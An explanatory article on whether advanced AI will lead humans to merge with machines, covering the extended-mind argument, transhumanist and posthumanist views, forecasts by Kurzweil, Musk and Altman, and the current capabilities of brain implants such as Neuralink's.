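# Would advanced AI lead humans to merge with machines, or to cooperate with them, rather than to conflict?

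## What does merging with a machine mean?

Human–machine merger is the idea that a person and an artificial intelligence could join so closely and lastingly that they work as one system. Engineers, philosophers and novelists have discussed versions of it for more than sixty years. Some technologists, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, expect that building AI more capable than people will lead to such a merger. Some also recommend it as the best way to avoid conflict between humans and machines.

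People use "merging" loosely, to mean anything from consulting a chatbot all day at work to running a mind on a computer after the brain is gone. Merging has five degrees, from the loosest tie between human and machine to the closest.

| Degree | What joins what | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on an external AI | A person's working habits and an AI system, through a screen, keyboard or voice | Yes |
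| An AI that counts as part of one's thinking | The same person and system, but the AI now does a job that memory or reasoning would otherwise do | Philosophers disagree |
| An implant that links brain and AI | Nerve cells and a computer, through electrodes | In part: some patients have implants that restore lost abilities, but none adds an AI as a new faculty of thought |
| Step-by-step replacement of brain tissue | Living tissue and artificial parts that take over its work piece by piece | No |
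| Uploading | A person's mind and the computer that runs a copy of it, with no living tissue left | No |

A person could begin to merge with an AI once it counts as part of their thinking, which doesn't require surgery. Relying on the AI isn't enough by itself. Someone who gives up an AI service may lose a lot of convenience, but the person and the service were always separate systems.

Physical closeness between a person and a machine also doesn't settle which of them is in charge. *Vocabulary at the Living–Machine Interface*, a review of the terms researchers use for hybrids of living things and machines, finds three traditions that place agency (the power to form aims and act on them) differently. Cybernetic writers treat the machine as an extension of an embodied agent. Researchers who study distributed cognition find agency spread across people and equipment, and those who study "hybrid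 intelligence" treat it as something to adjust for each task.

### Otto's notebook

Two philosophers, Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, gave the best-known argument that something outside the body can be part of a mind. (A footnote lists them in order of their degree of belief in the thesis, which puts Andy Clark ahead of David Chalmers.)

Clark and Chalmers start from the video game Tetris, in which a player fits falling shapes into slots. Turning a shape in imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to select the button. They then imagine a player with a neural implant that rotates the shape as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of that player's thinking. The button does the same job, and anyone who excludes it because it lies outside the skull has assumed that thinking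 stops at the skull, which is the point in dispute. Their rule is that if a process would count as thinking had it happened in the head, it counts as thinking wherever it happens.

Clark and Chalmers extend the argument from processes to beliefs with the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, reads that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Inga, whose memory is sound, recalls the address and walks there too. She clearly believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. They hold that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. A twin of Otto with "51st Street" in his notebook would walk to 51st Street, even if his brain and body were identical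 to Otto's.

Four features of the case make it convincing, on their account:

- Constant availability: Otto rarely acts on such matters without the notebook.
- Easy access: he gets the information without difficulty.
- Automatic trust: he endorses what he reads as soon as he reads it.
- Past endorsement: he consciously accepted each entry at some earlier time, which is why it is there.

They treat the first three as crucial but call the last arguable, since a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering.

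Clark and Chalmers answer several attempts to find a deeper difference between Otto and Inga. A thief could take Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could also interfere with Inga's brain. Otto has to read his entry while Inga simply remembers, but they reply that within the combined system of man and notebook, reading is closer to an internal flow of information than to perception. Their answer about bandwidth matters most for AI. Otto's link to his notebook is much poorer than the link between Inga's memory and the rest of her brain. So they imagine Lucy, whose biological memory is poorly connected to the rest of her mind, and point out that she still believes what she can readily retrieve. If they are right, two systems don't need a fast connection to become one, and a person could in principle merge with an AI through a telephone.

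Clark and Chalmers allow that experiences may depend on the brain alone, so their argument gives no reason to think that consciousness spreads into a notebook or an AI. They do extend their argument to the self. In their view, Otto is a coupling of organism and notebook, and interfering with the notebook might in some cases be as serious as interfering with his person.

### An AI assistant under the same conditions

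In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought that the internet would probably fail several of their criteria, except for someone unusually reliant on computers and unusually trusting. An AI assistant on a phone does better, since asking it a question is hardly more trouble than leafing through a notebook. It is usually available, but that depends on other people. Clark, in an article in New Scientist, worries that people who extend their minds into generative AI and other online services become vulnerable if those services stop. A brief outage need not matter, since Inga does not lose her beliefs when she sleeps. A company could also withdraw or alter the assistant, which is a more serious problem and one that Otto's notebook does not have. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, proposes maintainability as a further criterion for such cases.

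An AI assistant mostly fails the condition of past endorsement, because it composes sentences that its user has never seen, whereas Otto wrote the entries in his notebook himself. An assistant that searches the user's own notes comes closer to meeting the condition. Philosophers are also interested in systems that look up documents in an outside store before answering, because the language model itself then begins to resemble Otto, relying on the store as he relies on his notebook. One such chatbot, Digital Andy, draws on stored philosophical material without further training. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) ask whether it is an extended system in its own right.

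Automatic trust is the hardest of the three crucial conditions to justify, because users give it easily and often shouldn't. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) identifies automatic endorsement as the main way human-AI teams fail. Someone who uses a language model well checks its answers, so the paper describes the model as "consulted, not extended." The paper prefers the looser idea of an "AI extender," which José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold proposed in 2019 and which doesn't require automatic trust. Unlike notebooks, extenders adapt and have abilities of their own, and these features bring risks. Users may lose their own skills or become dependent on the tool, and someone may manipulate them through it.

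Whether an AI counts as part of a person's mind matters more for some kinds of thinking, such as ethical reasoning. *AI as IA* (2025) considers Theodore, who consults an AI adviser on ethical questions. One could argue that if the adviser has become an extension of his mind, its ethical reasoning is authentically his. But this argument requires Theodore to endorse the advice more or less automatically, and many people would think that someone who took moral advice that way had stopped reasoning.

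Clark returned to the question in a 2025 paper on generative AI. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he argued that AI systems can in principle be parts of an extended mind, and called for "extended cognitive hygiene," the critical habits that keep people's own thinking from degrading when they delegate some of it. These habits are compatible with automatic trust if most of the checking comes first, so that a user learns by testing where an assistant is dependable and then relies on it there without checking again. Clark and Chalmers already allowed for trust confined to particular domains, as when a regular diner relies on a waiter to remember his favourite meals. On this reading, an assistant could be part of someone's mind for appointments and spelling but remain an outside adviser on medicine.

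### Two uses of "posthuman"

People often call the result of a merger "posthuman," and two schools of thought use that word for different things.

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go far beyond present human abilities and lifespans. *The Transhumanist FAQ*, intended as a consensus statement of the movement's basics, defines posthumans as possible future beings whose basic capacities so far exceed those of present humans that they no longer clearly count as human. Debates about merging with AI usually use "posthuman" in this sense, for beings that descend from humans or result from changing them.

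Critical posthumanism is a school in the humanities that denies that humans are sharply separate from animals and machines, or rank above them. *Un Learning to Be Human* (2024) presents it as a radical continuation of poststructuralism (theory that questions fixed identities) under new conditions such as climate change and digitalisation. Its theorists, who include Donna Haraway and Rosi Braidotti, are rethinking what humans already are and do not necessarily expect a successor to humanity.

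Ferrando (2013), in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms*, explains why readers confuse transhumanism with posthumanism. Both movements took shape in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and both regard the human as something that changes. They disagree about humanism. Transhumanists extend the Enlightenment's confidence in reason and progress, while posthumanists reject the old ranking of beings with humans at the top, and would not put machines there instead. Ferrando sides with the posthumanists and faults transhumanism for ignoring how the same ranking once excluded women, slaves and others from full humanity. The two movements also understand merger differently. Transhumanists see it as a change that may or may not happen, while critical posthumanists doubt that people and their tools were ever separate enough for "merger" to describe an event.

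### From symbiosis to the Singularity

The modern discussion begins with *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), by J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist and computing pioneer. He took his model from the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can do without the other, and hoped that brains and computers would soon work together just as closely. He had kept a record of his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, which meant finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. Computers could take over that work. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, "at least in the early years."

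Licklider did not expect the partnership to last. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, but he valued symbiosis for the long interim before then. A study group on Air Force research had estimated that machines would do little militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

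Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, had a less biological picture. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) treats a trained person and that person's artifacts, language and methods as one system, and proposes to improve the whole. In his example, an architect designs a house on a screen with the help of a computer "clerk," which draws the excavation, looks up answers in handbooks and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road on midsummer mornings. Nothing enters the architect's body, and the architect makes every design decision. Engelbart still expected large gains, because he thought native intelligence seldom limited a person's effectiveness.

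Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, went much further in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He imagined a robot surgeon that works through a conscious patient's brain layer by layer. The surgeon simulates each layer on a computer, lets the patient compare the simulation with the original, and then removes the tissue. By the end, the skull is empty and the mind runs on the computer. The operation combines gradual replacement with uploading. Whether the patient survives depends on which theory of personal identity is correct.

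In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030, and that the human era would end soon after. He called that point the Singularity because existing ways of predicting the future would fail there. AI was one way to reach it, and another was intelligence amplification, in which computers and networks raise people's own abilities. Vinge thought amplification was very likely the easier route, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind.

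Vinge thought a direct link into the brain might be feasible at a low bit rate (the amount of information it carries each second), and that even 100 bits per second would greatly help some stroke patients. Tapping the nerve fibres that serve vision might yield about a million bits per second, but would require a vast web of electrodes, placed very exactly. He thought it would be harder still to add a fast channel to the paths the brain already has. He suggested that such a channel might have to grow along with the brain, and proposed experiments on animal embryos.

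### Merger, cooperation, conflict and loss of control

Arguments for merging often treat it as the alternative to fighting, which makes the two sound like rival endings to one story. At least four outcomes need separating:

- Merger: human minds and AI come to work as single systems.
- Cooperation: humans and AI remain separate beings and deal with each other to mutual benefit.
- Conflict: some party uses force, or the threat of it, against another.
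- Gradual loss of control: people hand over one decision after another until they no longer steer their own future, though nobody has seized power.

Merger concerns where one mind stops and another starts, cooperation and conflict concern how minds treat each other, and loss of control concerns who decides. An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others, so the outcomes can occur together, or in different parts of the world at the same time. Licklider described a mild loss of control in 1960, when he wrote that the human operators left in some large automated systems were there more to help than to be helped, mostly doing jobs that engineers had failed to automate. This could happen to a person with an implant as easily as to a person at a desk.

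Merger and conflict can happen together. If two states at war gave their officers brain implants, every officer might form one system with an AI, and the war would continue. People who had merged could also dominate people who had not. Vinge hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be the safer route to the Singularity, but he admitted that he could not show it. One of his early readers warned that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite." Vinge himself worried that people have evolved over millions of years to see competition as deadly, so he thought a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one with a human core.

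## Why would building advanced AI lead people to merge with it?

People who expect humans to merge with AI usually give one or more of three reasons: competition will push people into it, AI will help build the technology, and people have already started merging with machines through their phones. Someone could accept all three predictions and still dread the result.

### Competition

Elon Musk gave the competitive argument its best-known form in 2016, the year he founded the brain-implant company Neuralink. Ricker, in *Elon Musk*, reports him telling a conference that year that people are already cyborgs but could become pets, and that the solution is a symbiotic merger with digital intelligence. Written out, the argument runs:

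1. AI will outperform unaided people at most of the things that bring income, influence and security.
2. People who join closely with AI will keep up, and everyone else will fall behind.
3. Most people won't accept falling behind if they can avoid it.
4. Therefore most people will merge.

Musk supports the second premise by pointing to speed. According to Muskwiki's *Merging with AI*, a fan site's summary of his 2024 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he thinks of a person's computers as a third layer of mind, on top of the limbic system (roughly, drives and emotions) and the cortex. A good implant would replace the keyboard and screen, which slow communication between the computers and the brain.

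Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, adds that competition between people could push them to merge. In *Humanity's Next Leap*, an early 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, he argues that augmenting the brain is probably the only way to keep up with the information and invention that AI will produce. He also expects those who merge to outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so." People could then merge without wanting to, because anyone who abstained would lose ground, even though nobody would get ahead if everyone enhanced. This worries Ball more than anything else in the essay. He is deeply sceptical of regulating how people merge, but he doubts that markets alone will protect those who opt out and expects governments will have to.

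The second premise looks weak, partly because of Ball's own forecast. He expects everyone to have a personal AI assistant before long, then the equivalent of a company of ten people, then a hundred, then a thousand. The owner could direct such a company by talking, as chief executives of large organisations do, and it isn't obvious how much a direct connection to the brain would add. Ball's best answer is that people know a great deal that they can't put into words. An AI with access to brain data might pick up the half-formed connections behind an essay someone wants to write, and produce the essay in seconds. That would be an advantage over typing, but nobody has built such a system, and Ball allows that a breakthrough in ordinary user interface design might be enough.

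The third premise has some support. Fortune (2026) cites a study by Udacity, an online-learning company, in which 61 per cent of white-collar workers believed that AI could replace their job within a couple of years. But people who fear falling behind can also get better at using AI without merging with it, or vote for limits on it. They may also refuse a particular kind of merger, however useful. UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI and a prominent advocate of merging, has said he would not have anything implanted in his head, though he would love to think a question and have ChatGPT answer it.

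Even if competition would make people want to merge with machines, it doesn't give them the means to do so. People have long wanted to stop ageing, and they still have no treatment that does it. Today's demand for brain implants also comes from medical need, not competition. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* explains that Neuralink's recipients have paralysis or ALS (a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling movement), and that they accept experimental hardware because even its earliest versions could help them. The competitive argument therefore works only if something other than competition produces the device.

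### Technical convergence

Some technologists think AI itself will supply it. Their argument is about engineering and doesn't depend on what anyone wants:

1. What holds brain-computer interfaces back is mostly a set of problems in reading noisy signals, in biology and in device design.
2. AI is quickly getting better at solving such problems.
3. Therefore a society that builds very advanced AI will also become able to build interfaces good enough for a merger.

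According to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), AI will speed up research in neuroscience, bioengineering and devices, and AI software will then work out what a user intends from limited and noisy signals.

There is good evidence that AI can read signals from the body and brain. Ball points out that it can detect respiratory disease from a single cough and type 2 diabetes from a patient's voice, and that researchers at Meta have used it with magnetic recordings of the brain to guess which objects people were picturing. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a man with ALS used the implant independently every day for two years.

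However, software can't recover information that the sensors never picked up, and sensors are improving more slowly. Merge Labs, the company OpenAI was investing in, was founded to work on them. It emerged from secrecy on 15 January 2026 with $252 million in seed funding, according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026). Altman co-founded it in a personal capacity and sits on its board. Other investors include Bain Capital and the video-game developer Gabe Newell. in.gr's *Το σχέδιο του Σαμ Άλτμαν, CEO της OpenAI* reports that OpenAI made the largest single investment, of an undisclosed amount.

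Merge Labs wants to reach far more neurons than existing implants do, without putting electrodes into brain tissue. Electrodes go only a few millimetres deep and detect only the cells near them. Ultrasound can travel many centimetres and still pick out detail down to about a tenth of a millimetre. It shows the activity of individual neurons less clearly, so the company hopes to get proteins into the neurons that would make this activity easier to detect. It hasn't disclosed how. The likely method is gene therapy, but Core Memory notes that no current gene therapy could spread widely enough across the brain, and that making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Most of the other technology the company would need doesn't yet exist in a usable form either.

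Alex Blania, one of the company's founders, told Core Memory that a lot of scientific risk remains and that the work will probably take many years. In its announcement, the company describes the effort as one to think about "in decades rather than years."

Altman's timetable for AI is much shorter. The New Indian Express' *AI will disrupt jobs; but new opportunities will emerge* (2026) reports that he told a summit in India in February that early versions of true superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field) might be only a couple of years away. He also said that more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them by the end of 2028, though he acknowledged that he could be wrong. ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that at the start of December he said progress had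 accelerated sharply during the year and that he expected it to accelerate again in 2027.

If both timetables are roughly right, superintelligence will arrive many years before the interface does. AI might shorten the gap by designing better proteins and devices, and a superintelligence might shorten it a great deal. But some of the work takes time however clever the designer is, because doctors have to wait two years to learn whether an implant still works after two years in someone's head. Neuralink's record is also a reason for caution. Fortune's *Neuralink* page lists an April 2017 headline that described Musk's mission as linking human brains with computers in four years. According to *The Merge*, Vance's story for LIFE magazine, the company's first human implant came nearly seven years later, in January 2024. The recipient, Noland Arbaugh, is paralysed from the neck down and uses it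 to control a computer.

The competitive argument for merging depends on whether the interface or superintelligence comes first. If people need to merge to keep up with AI, an interface that arrives decades after superintelligence is too late. They might still merge eventually, perhaps with a device that the AI designed, but by then AI would have been far ahead of them for years. So even if humans and machines converge in the long run, that may not achieve Musk's aim of letting people keep up with AI.

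AI also improves the alternatives to an implant. Antena 3's *OpenAI construiește o nouă „casă” pentru AI* covers an October 2026 interview in which Altman explained why OpenAI wants to build a new kind of consumer hardware. He said that much of his life happens away from a computer and that his AI misses all of it. It can't easily follow a conversation in a room, or detect that a third person has walked in and that it should now keep a secret. A device that could do these things would make AI much more a part of its user's daily life from outside the body. As such devices improve, healthy people have less reason to want a brain implant.

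### Kurzweil's forecast

Ray Kurzweil gives the most detailed version of the convergence argument, including dates. He expects AI to reach human level by 2029. In a passage from *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), republished by Znews, he describes how people would then merge with it.

Kurzweil estimates that simulating a whole human brain would take about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, or less. A brain interface could ignore most of this computation, because much of it happens in deeper structures and some of it only regulates things like digestion. The interface would need to communicate with the upper layers of the neocortex, the sheet of tissue at the brain's surface that handles abstract thought. Kurzweil thinks this would take between millions and a few tens of millions of simultaneous connections. This number is a judgement, since it can't be derived from the figure for total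 computation.

Kurzweil predicts that at some point in the 2030s, tiny devices called nanobots will enter the brain through its capillaries, without surgery, and link the upper neocortex to simulated neurons in the cloud. People could then stack more artificial layers of cortex on top of the first. He compares this with the last time our ancestors gained extra neocortex, about two million years ago, which he thinks made them human. He also imagines a monkey watching a film. It might notice that the people on screen are talking, but it couldn't follow the dialogue or work out that metal armour means the film is set in the Middle Ages. He thinks art made for people with cloud-connected brains would be as far beyond us as the film is beyond the monkey.

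The skull would no longer limit the size of a mind, and part of the mind would run on hardware millions of times faster than living tissue. Human intelligence would eventually grow by a factor of millions. This growth is the core of what Kurzweil means by the Singularity, which he dates to 2045. (Some reports give 2045 as the year when merging begins, but in the book it begins in the 2030s.)

The AI half of this schedule has held up well so far, but the interface half has a long way to go. Kurzweil notes that the device in Neuralink's first patient had 1,024 electrodes. An electrode isn't equivalent to one of his connections, but comparing them gives a rough sense of the gap. Going from 1,024 to one million takes about ten doublings, and going to ten million takes about thirteen, so engineers would have to double the number every 14 to 19 months from January 2024 to get there by the end of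 2039. Chip designers have kept up a similar pace for decades, though without the added difficulty of working inside a living brain.

Kurzweil acknowledges some of the difficulty. He discusses a 2020 study, funded by Facebook, in which researchers recorded brain activity from 250 electrodes and used AI to match it to words. They got the error rate as low as 3 per cent, but the vocabulary was only 250 words, and Facebook ended the project in 2021. Kurzweil asks whether the method would scale to a larger vocabulary. He also says that extending the neocortex requires two-way communication with a vast number of neurons, so reading signals is only part of the task.

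A further doubt is whether the brain could use the connections. Kurzweil's comparison with human evolution assumes that the brain would take up simulated neurons as it once took up extra cortex. But that cortex evolved with the rest of the brain and develops alongside it in every child. Vinge suspected that a fast artificial channel would also have to grow with the brain. If so, adults may be unable to make much use of one.

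In September 2026, Kurzweil joined Subsense, a Palo Alto company trying to build something of the kind, as a product and vision adviser. According to IBTimes Australia's *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*, users would inhale charged nanoparticles that travel into the brain, and a headset with magnetic coils would use the particles to read or stimulate neurons. "Ultimately, we want to merge the smartphone with the brain," Kurzweil said at the event that announced his role. The headset displayed there was a non-working mock-up. Subsense has raised $27 million and is running tests, including experiments on mice. It hopes to begin human trials as early as 2027, and its first targets are Parkinson's disease and epilepsy. Even if all of this goes to plan, it leaves very little time to reach tens of millions of connections in the 2030s.

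### Continuity

In 2017 the guesses in Silicon Valley for the year of the merger mostly fell between 2025 and 2075. Altman, in *The Merge*, a blog post of that year, thought that asking for a year was a mistake, because the merger was a gradual process and had already started. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Phones, social media feeds and search engines already steer what people do, feel and think.
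2. Being steered in this way is an early stage of merging.
3. People and algorithms keep changing each other, and probably nothing will stop them.
4. Therefore the merger has begun and will deepen.

Altman cited his own experience as evidence for the first premise. He found it very hard to resist what the algorithms steered him toward, and had been extremely addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to fight it. In a footnote, he compared the capture of people's attention to an epidemic of sugar consumption and said he was angry and unhappy more often than before.

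The trouble is in the second premise, because one party can strongly influence another while the two remain separate and want different things. A casino steers its customers, for example, but nobody thinks a gambler has merged with the casino. Altman's examples are mostly of this kind, and he says himself that the algorithms pursue whatever their creators tell them to pursue. Otto uses his notebook to get where he already wanted to go, whereas a feed that keeps someone scrolling past midnight does nearly the opposite, and Altman fought it as people fight a bad habit. His examples fit gradual loss of control better than merger.

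Musk and Ball have better examples. A phone that stores someone's appointments does a job that memory would otherwise do. Ball wears earphones that filter the noise around him and soften sudden sounds, so software partly determines what he hears. He traces the process back to writing, which let people examine their own thoughts and build chains of reasoning too long to hold in the head. These tools might count as part of a person's thinking or perception. But if writing counts as merging, people have been merging with their tools for thousands of years, and such a long history is little help in predicting whether they will connect their brains to AI this century.

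Altman uses the word even more broadly. In *The Merge*, he writes that people might plug electrodes into their brains or might "just become really close friends with a chatbot." Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that befriending a chatbot isn't a merger at all, which seems right, since friends remain separate beings. The same essay quotes him telling The New Yorker in 2016 that the "full-on-crazy version" would be to upload our brains into the cloud, and that he would love that. Using the word this broadly makes it easy to show that "the merge" has begun, but much harder to infer anything about uploading from how much people look at their phones.

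The prediction that the process will deepen has the same problem. People may well rely on AI more every year, and Altman's planned hardware would help them do so, but this could continue for decades without anyone getting an implant. Unlike a better phone, a brain implant requires surgery, regulatory approval and solutions to many unsolved problems in biology.

Altman doubted in 2017 that anything could stop it, arguing that scientific advances eventually happen unless physics rules them out. Ball thought that hard limits on AI would commit governments to policing the spread of software by force, anywhere in the world. By June 2026 Altman was less fatalistic. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), a plan for OpenAI, calls for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier AI development when necessary. Slower development might delay the merger, or make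 it more feasible by giving interfaces more time to catch up.

### How Altman's wording changed

In 2017 Altman said people could either serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out what a successful merge looks like. He thought a merge was probably the best case, partly because he expected humans and AI to fight otherwise.

In his public statements in 2026, Altman describes AI as a tool. In *Our principles*, an April statement for OpenAI, Altman (2026) wrote that AI would give people more capability and agency. Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI* quotes a post on X in which he said the aim was to "augment and elevate" people, not to build entities to replace them. The June plan rejects a future in which AI automates everything as unfulfilling and dangerous, and gives people the long-term job of deciding what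 is worth doing.

Some of this may be public relations. The economics writer Noah Smith notes in Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot* that American opinion had turned strongly against AI, and that OpenAI had a commercial reason to look friendlier to workers than its rival Anthropic. He thinks the change in message has been gradual, since Altman had been saying for a couple of years that people would find new things to do. Smith suspects that executives who keep repeating the new message may come to believe it and steer their research accordingly.

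Altman launched Merge Labs in the same year, so he hasn't given up on merging, but the stated reasons for it have changed. OpenAI's announcement describes brain interfaces as a natural, "human-centered" way to interact with AI, and gives the company's mission as maximising human ability, agency and experience. Blania told Core Memory that he came to think such a device was as important as artificial general intelligence, because it would make the technology meaningful to people and widen their experience of the world. Someone might want an interface for these reasons even if they were in no danger of being left behind.

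Altman's newer position, that people should keep control of AI, is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument that the merge had already begun. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he called handing control to AI a "terrible idea" and warned that it could happen by accident as well as by design. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* reports that he described this loss of control as one of two ways AI could go really wrong, the other being that one person, company or country becomes far too powerful. Yet in 2017 his first piece of evidence that the merge had begun was that "our phones control us." He could still defend a merger in which people keep making the decisions, but he could not then count phones that control their owners as a step towards it.

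## How much can brain interfaces do now?

Will Biederman, who developed the chip in Neuralink's first implants, estimates that only about a hundred people have ever received an implanted brain-computer interface (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Bridge Neurotech raises $13.5M to read brains with ultrasound, no implant*). The best of these devices let a paralysed person move a cursor about as quickly as other people move a mouse. They read from about a thousand points in a brain of nearly a hundred billion neurons and send no signals back into it.

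### From electrode to command

Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. Each thread is finer than a human hair, and a surgical robot places it within microns of the neurons it is meant to record, as UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* explains. The threads go into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. From there, a signal passes through four steps:

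1. Electrodes pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons use to signal, from the cells closest to them.
2. The implant sends a record of the spikes wirelessly to a computer or phone.
3. A decoder, which is a statistical model trained on earlier recordings, estimates which movement the person is attempting.
4. Software turns the estimate into a command, such as moving the cursor left or clicking.

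The user also has to learn. Tesla Mag (2026), which compiles the company's own publications, says participants begin by trying to move a hand. After a few minutes they stop thinking about the hand, and the cursor goes where they want.

The hard part is keeping a brain interface working from one day to the next. Electrodes shift slightly and the body's state changes, so a trained decoder gradually loses accuracy. Neuralink's participants used to spend about 55 minutes a week recalibrating theirs, according to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026). In October 2026 the company announced that it had trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of participants' brain activity, most of it not labeled with what the person was trying to do. The model learns patterns that stay stable while the raw signal drifts. For some users it cut calibration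 from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week, and in one experiment a decoder still worked about 20 months after its last calibration.

The hardware can fail too. Several threads slipped out of Noland Arbaugh's brain within weeks of his operation, and he lost control of the cursor until Neuralink changed its decoding software. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* records that he later set a personal best with only 15 per cent of his electrodes, about 150, active. His speed was within a fifth of the company's current record. At least for moving a cursor, then, speed doesn't rise in proportion to the number of electrodes.

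Besides decoding spikes, AI can now correct the decoded text and carry out tasks the user describes. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a typing system in which participants try to press keys with their fingers, a decoder turns the attempts into letters, and a language model corrects the text. Neuralink has connected its implant to Grok, an AI agent. According to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026), a man with ALS who can no longer move or speak unaided can silently describe a task to Grok, which carries it out on his computer.

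This is probably the closest anyone has come to linking a brain with an advanced AI, but it is still far from a merger that would add a new faculty of thought. The implant gives Grok an instruction, as a microphone would. That matters enormously to a man who can't use a microphone, but Grok has no more access to his reasoning than to a speaking user's.

### How to measure an interface's speed

Researchers often test cursor control with a grid. One cell lights up, the user selects it, and another lights up. They calculate the bit rate as:

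log<sub>2</sub>(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ seconds

N is the number of cells. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and the logarithm gives the number of such questions needed to pick out one cell. The formula uses N − 1 instead of N because it comes from typing tests in which one key deletes mistakes and adds nothing to the message. Wrong selections count against correct ones because a typist would have to delete them.

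A participant known as P15 set Neuralink's record of 11.32 bits per second in 2026. On a grid of 900 cells, each correct selection adds log<sub>2</sub>(899), or about 9.8 bits, and each wrong one subtracts the same amount. Someone who makes 60 more correct than wrong selections in a minute therefore reaches about 9.8 bits per second. Matching the record on that grid would take about 69.

These scores are hard to compare across laboratories. Neuralink says an able-bodied person using a mouse scores 8 to 10 bits per second. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* used a different task and formula and reported about 5 to 6 for the mouse. The Brainfingers interface, which needs no surgery, scored less than 0.5.

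Text has to be converted to bits separately, because a reader can often guess the next letter of an English sentence. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) count about one bit per character and five characters per word, so 40 words per minute is only 3.3 bits per second, though it may feel as demanding as a cursor task that scores three times as much.

### The leading devices

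On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its first pivotal trial, the kind of larger study the agency requires before a company can sell a device. The trial will test how well people with ALS can control computers and phones with the implant, and whether it stays safe and reliable over time. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the company has worked with more than 30 participants, up from 21 in January, and hasn't said how many the new trial will enrol. In January Neuralink also said it had recorded no serious device-related adverse events.

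Neuralink's fastest published language result comes from a speech implant, which reads the signals that would normally move the lips, tongue and larynx. Such implants can help people who still try to speak but produce no intelligible sound. One participant in the company's trial reached 75 words per minute in the first week, with an error rate of 5.8 per cent. Neuralink is aiming for 140, about the pace of conversation, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). A useful device must also be reliable, and the best evidence of reliability in a speech implant is still the University of California, Davis, device that a man with ALS used daily for two years.

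| System | User and task | Published result | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | One participant, moving a cursor | 11.32 bits per second | 11 |
| Neuralink | One participant, attempting to speak | 75 words per minute, 5.8% errors | 6 |
| Academic speech implant (2023) | Attempting to speak | 62 words per minute | 5 |
| Neuralink | Participants imagining finger movements on a keyboard | 40 words per minute | 3 |
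| Typing implant described by Brown University | One participant, attempting to type | 22 words per minute, 1.6% errors | 2 |
| Paradromics | Sheep hearing tones | More than 200 bits per second | More than 200 |

The last row describes a test in sheep. Paradromics, a company in Texas, says in *Think Fast* that its implant is 10 to 20 times faster than those Neuralink and academic groups have demonstrated in people. Its researchers played sequences of tones to the sheep, recorded from the auditory cortex, and used the recordings to work out which tones the sheep had heard. To produce text, they gave each character its own sequence of five tones. The sheep didn't have to choose anything, or know that the tones stood for letters.

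The experiment is good evidence that the hardware can pick up a lot of information with little delay, since the 200-bit rate came with a lag of 56 milliseconds. Delay matters because a decoder can look better by waiting for more data, but the wait makes conversation awkward. The experiment doesn't show how fast a person could express intentions through the same device. Paradromics has only recently started to find out. The FDA allowed it to begin a clinical study in November 2025, and Michigan Medicine has since enrolled the first participant.

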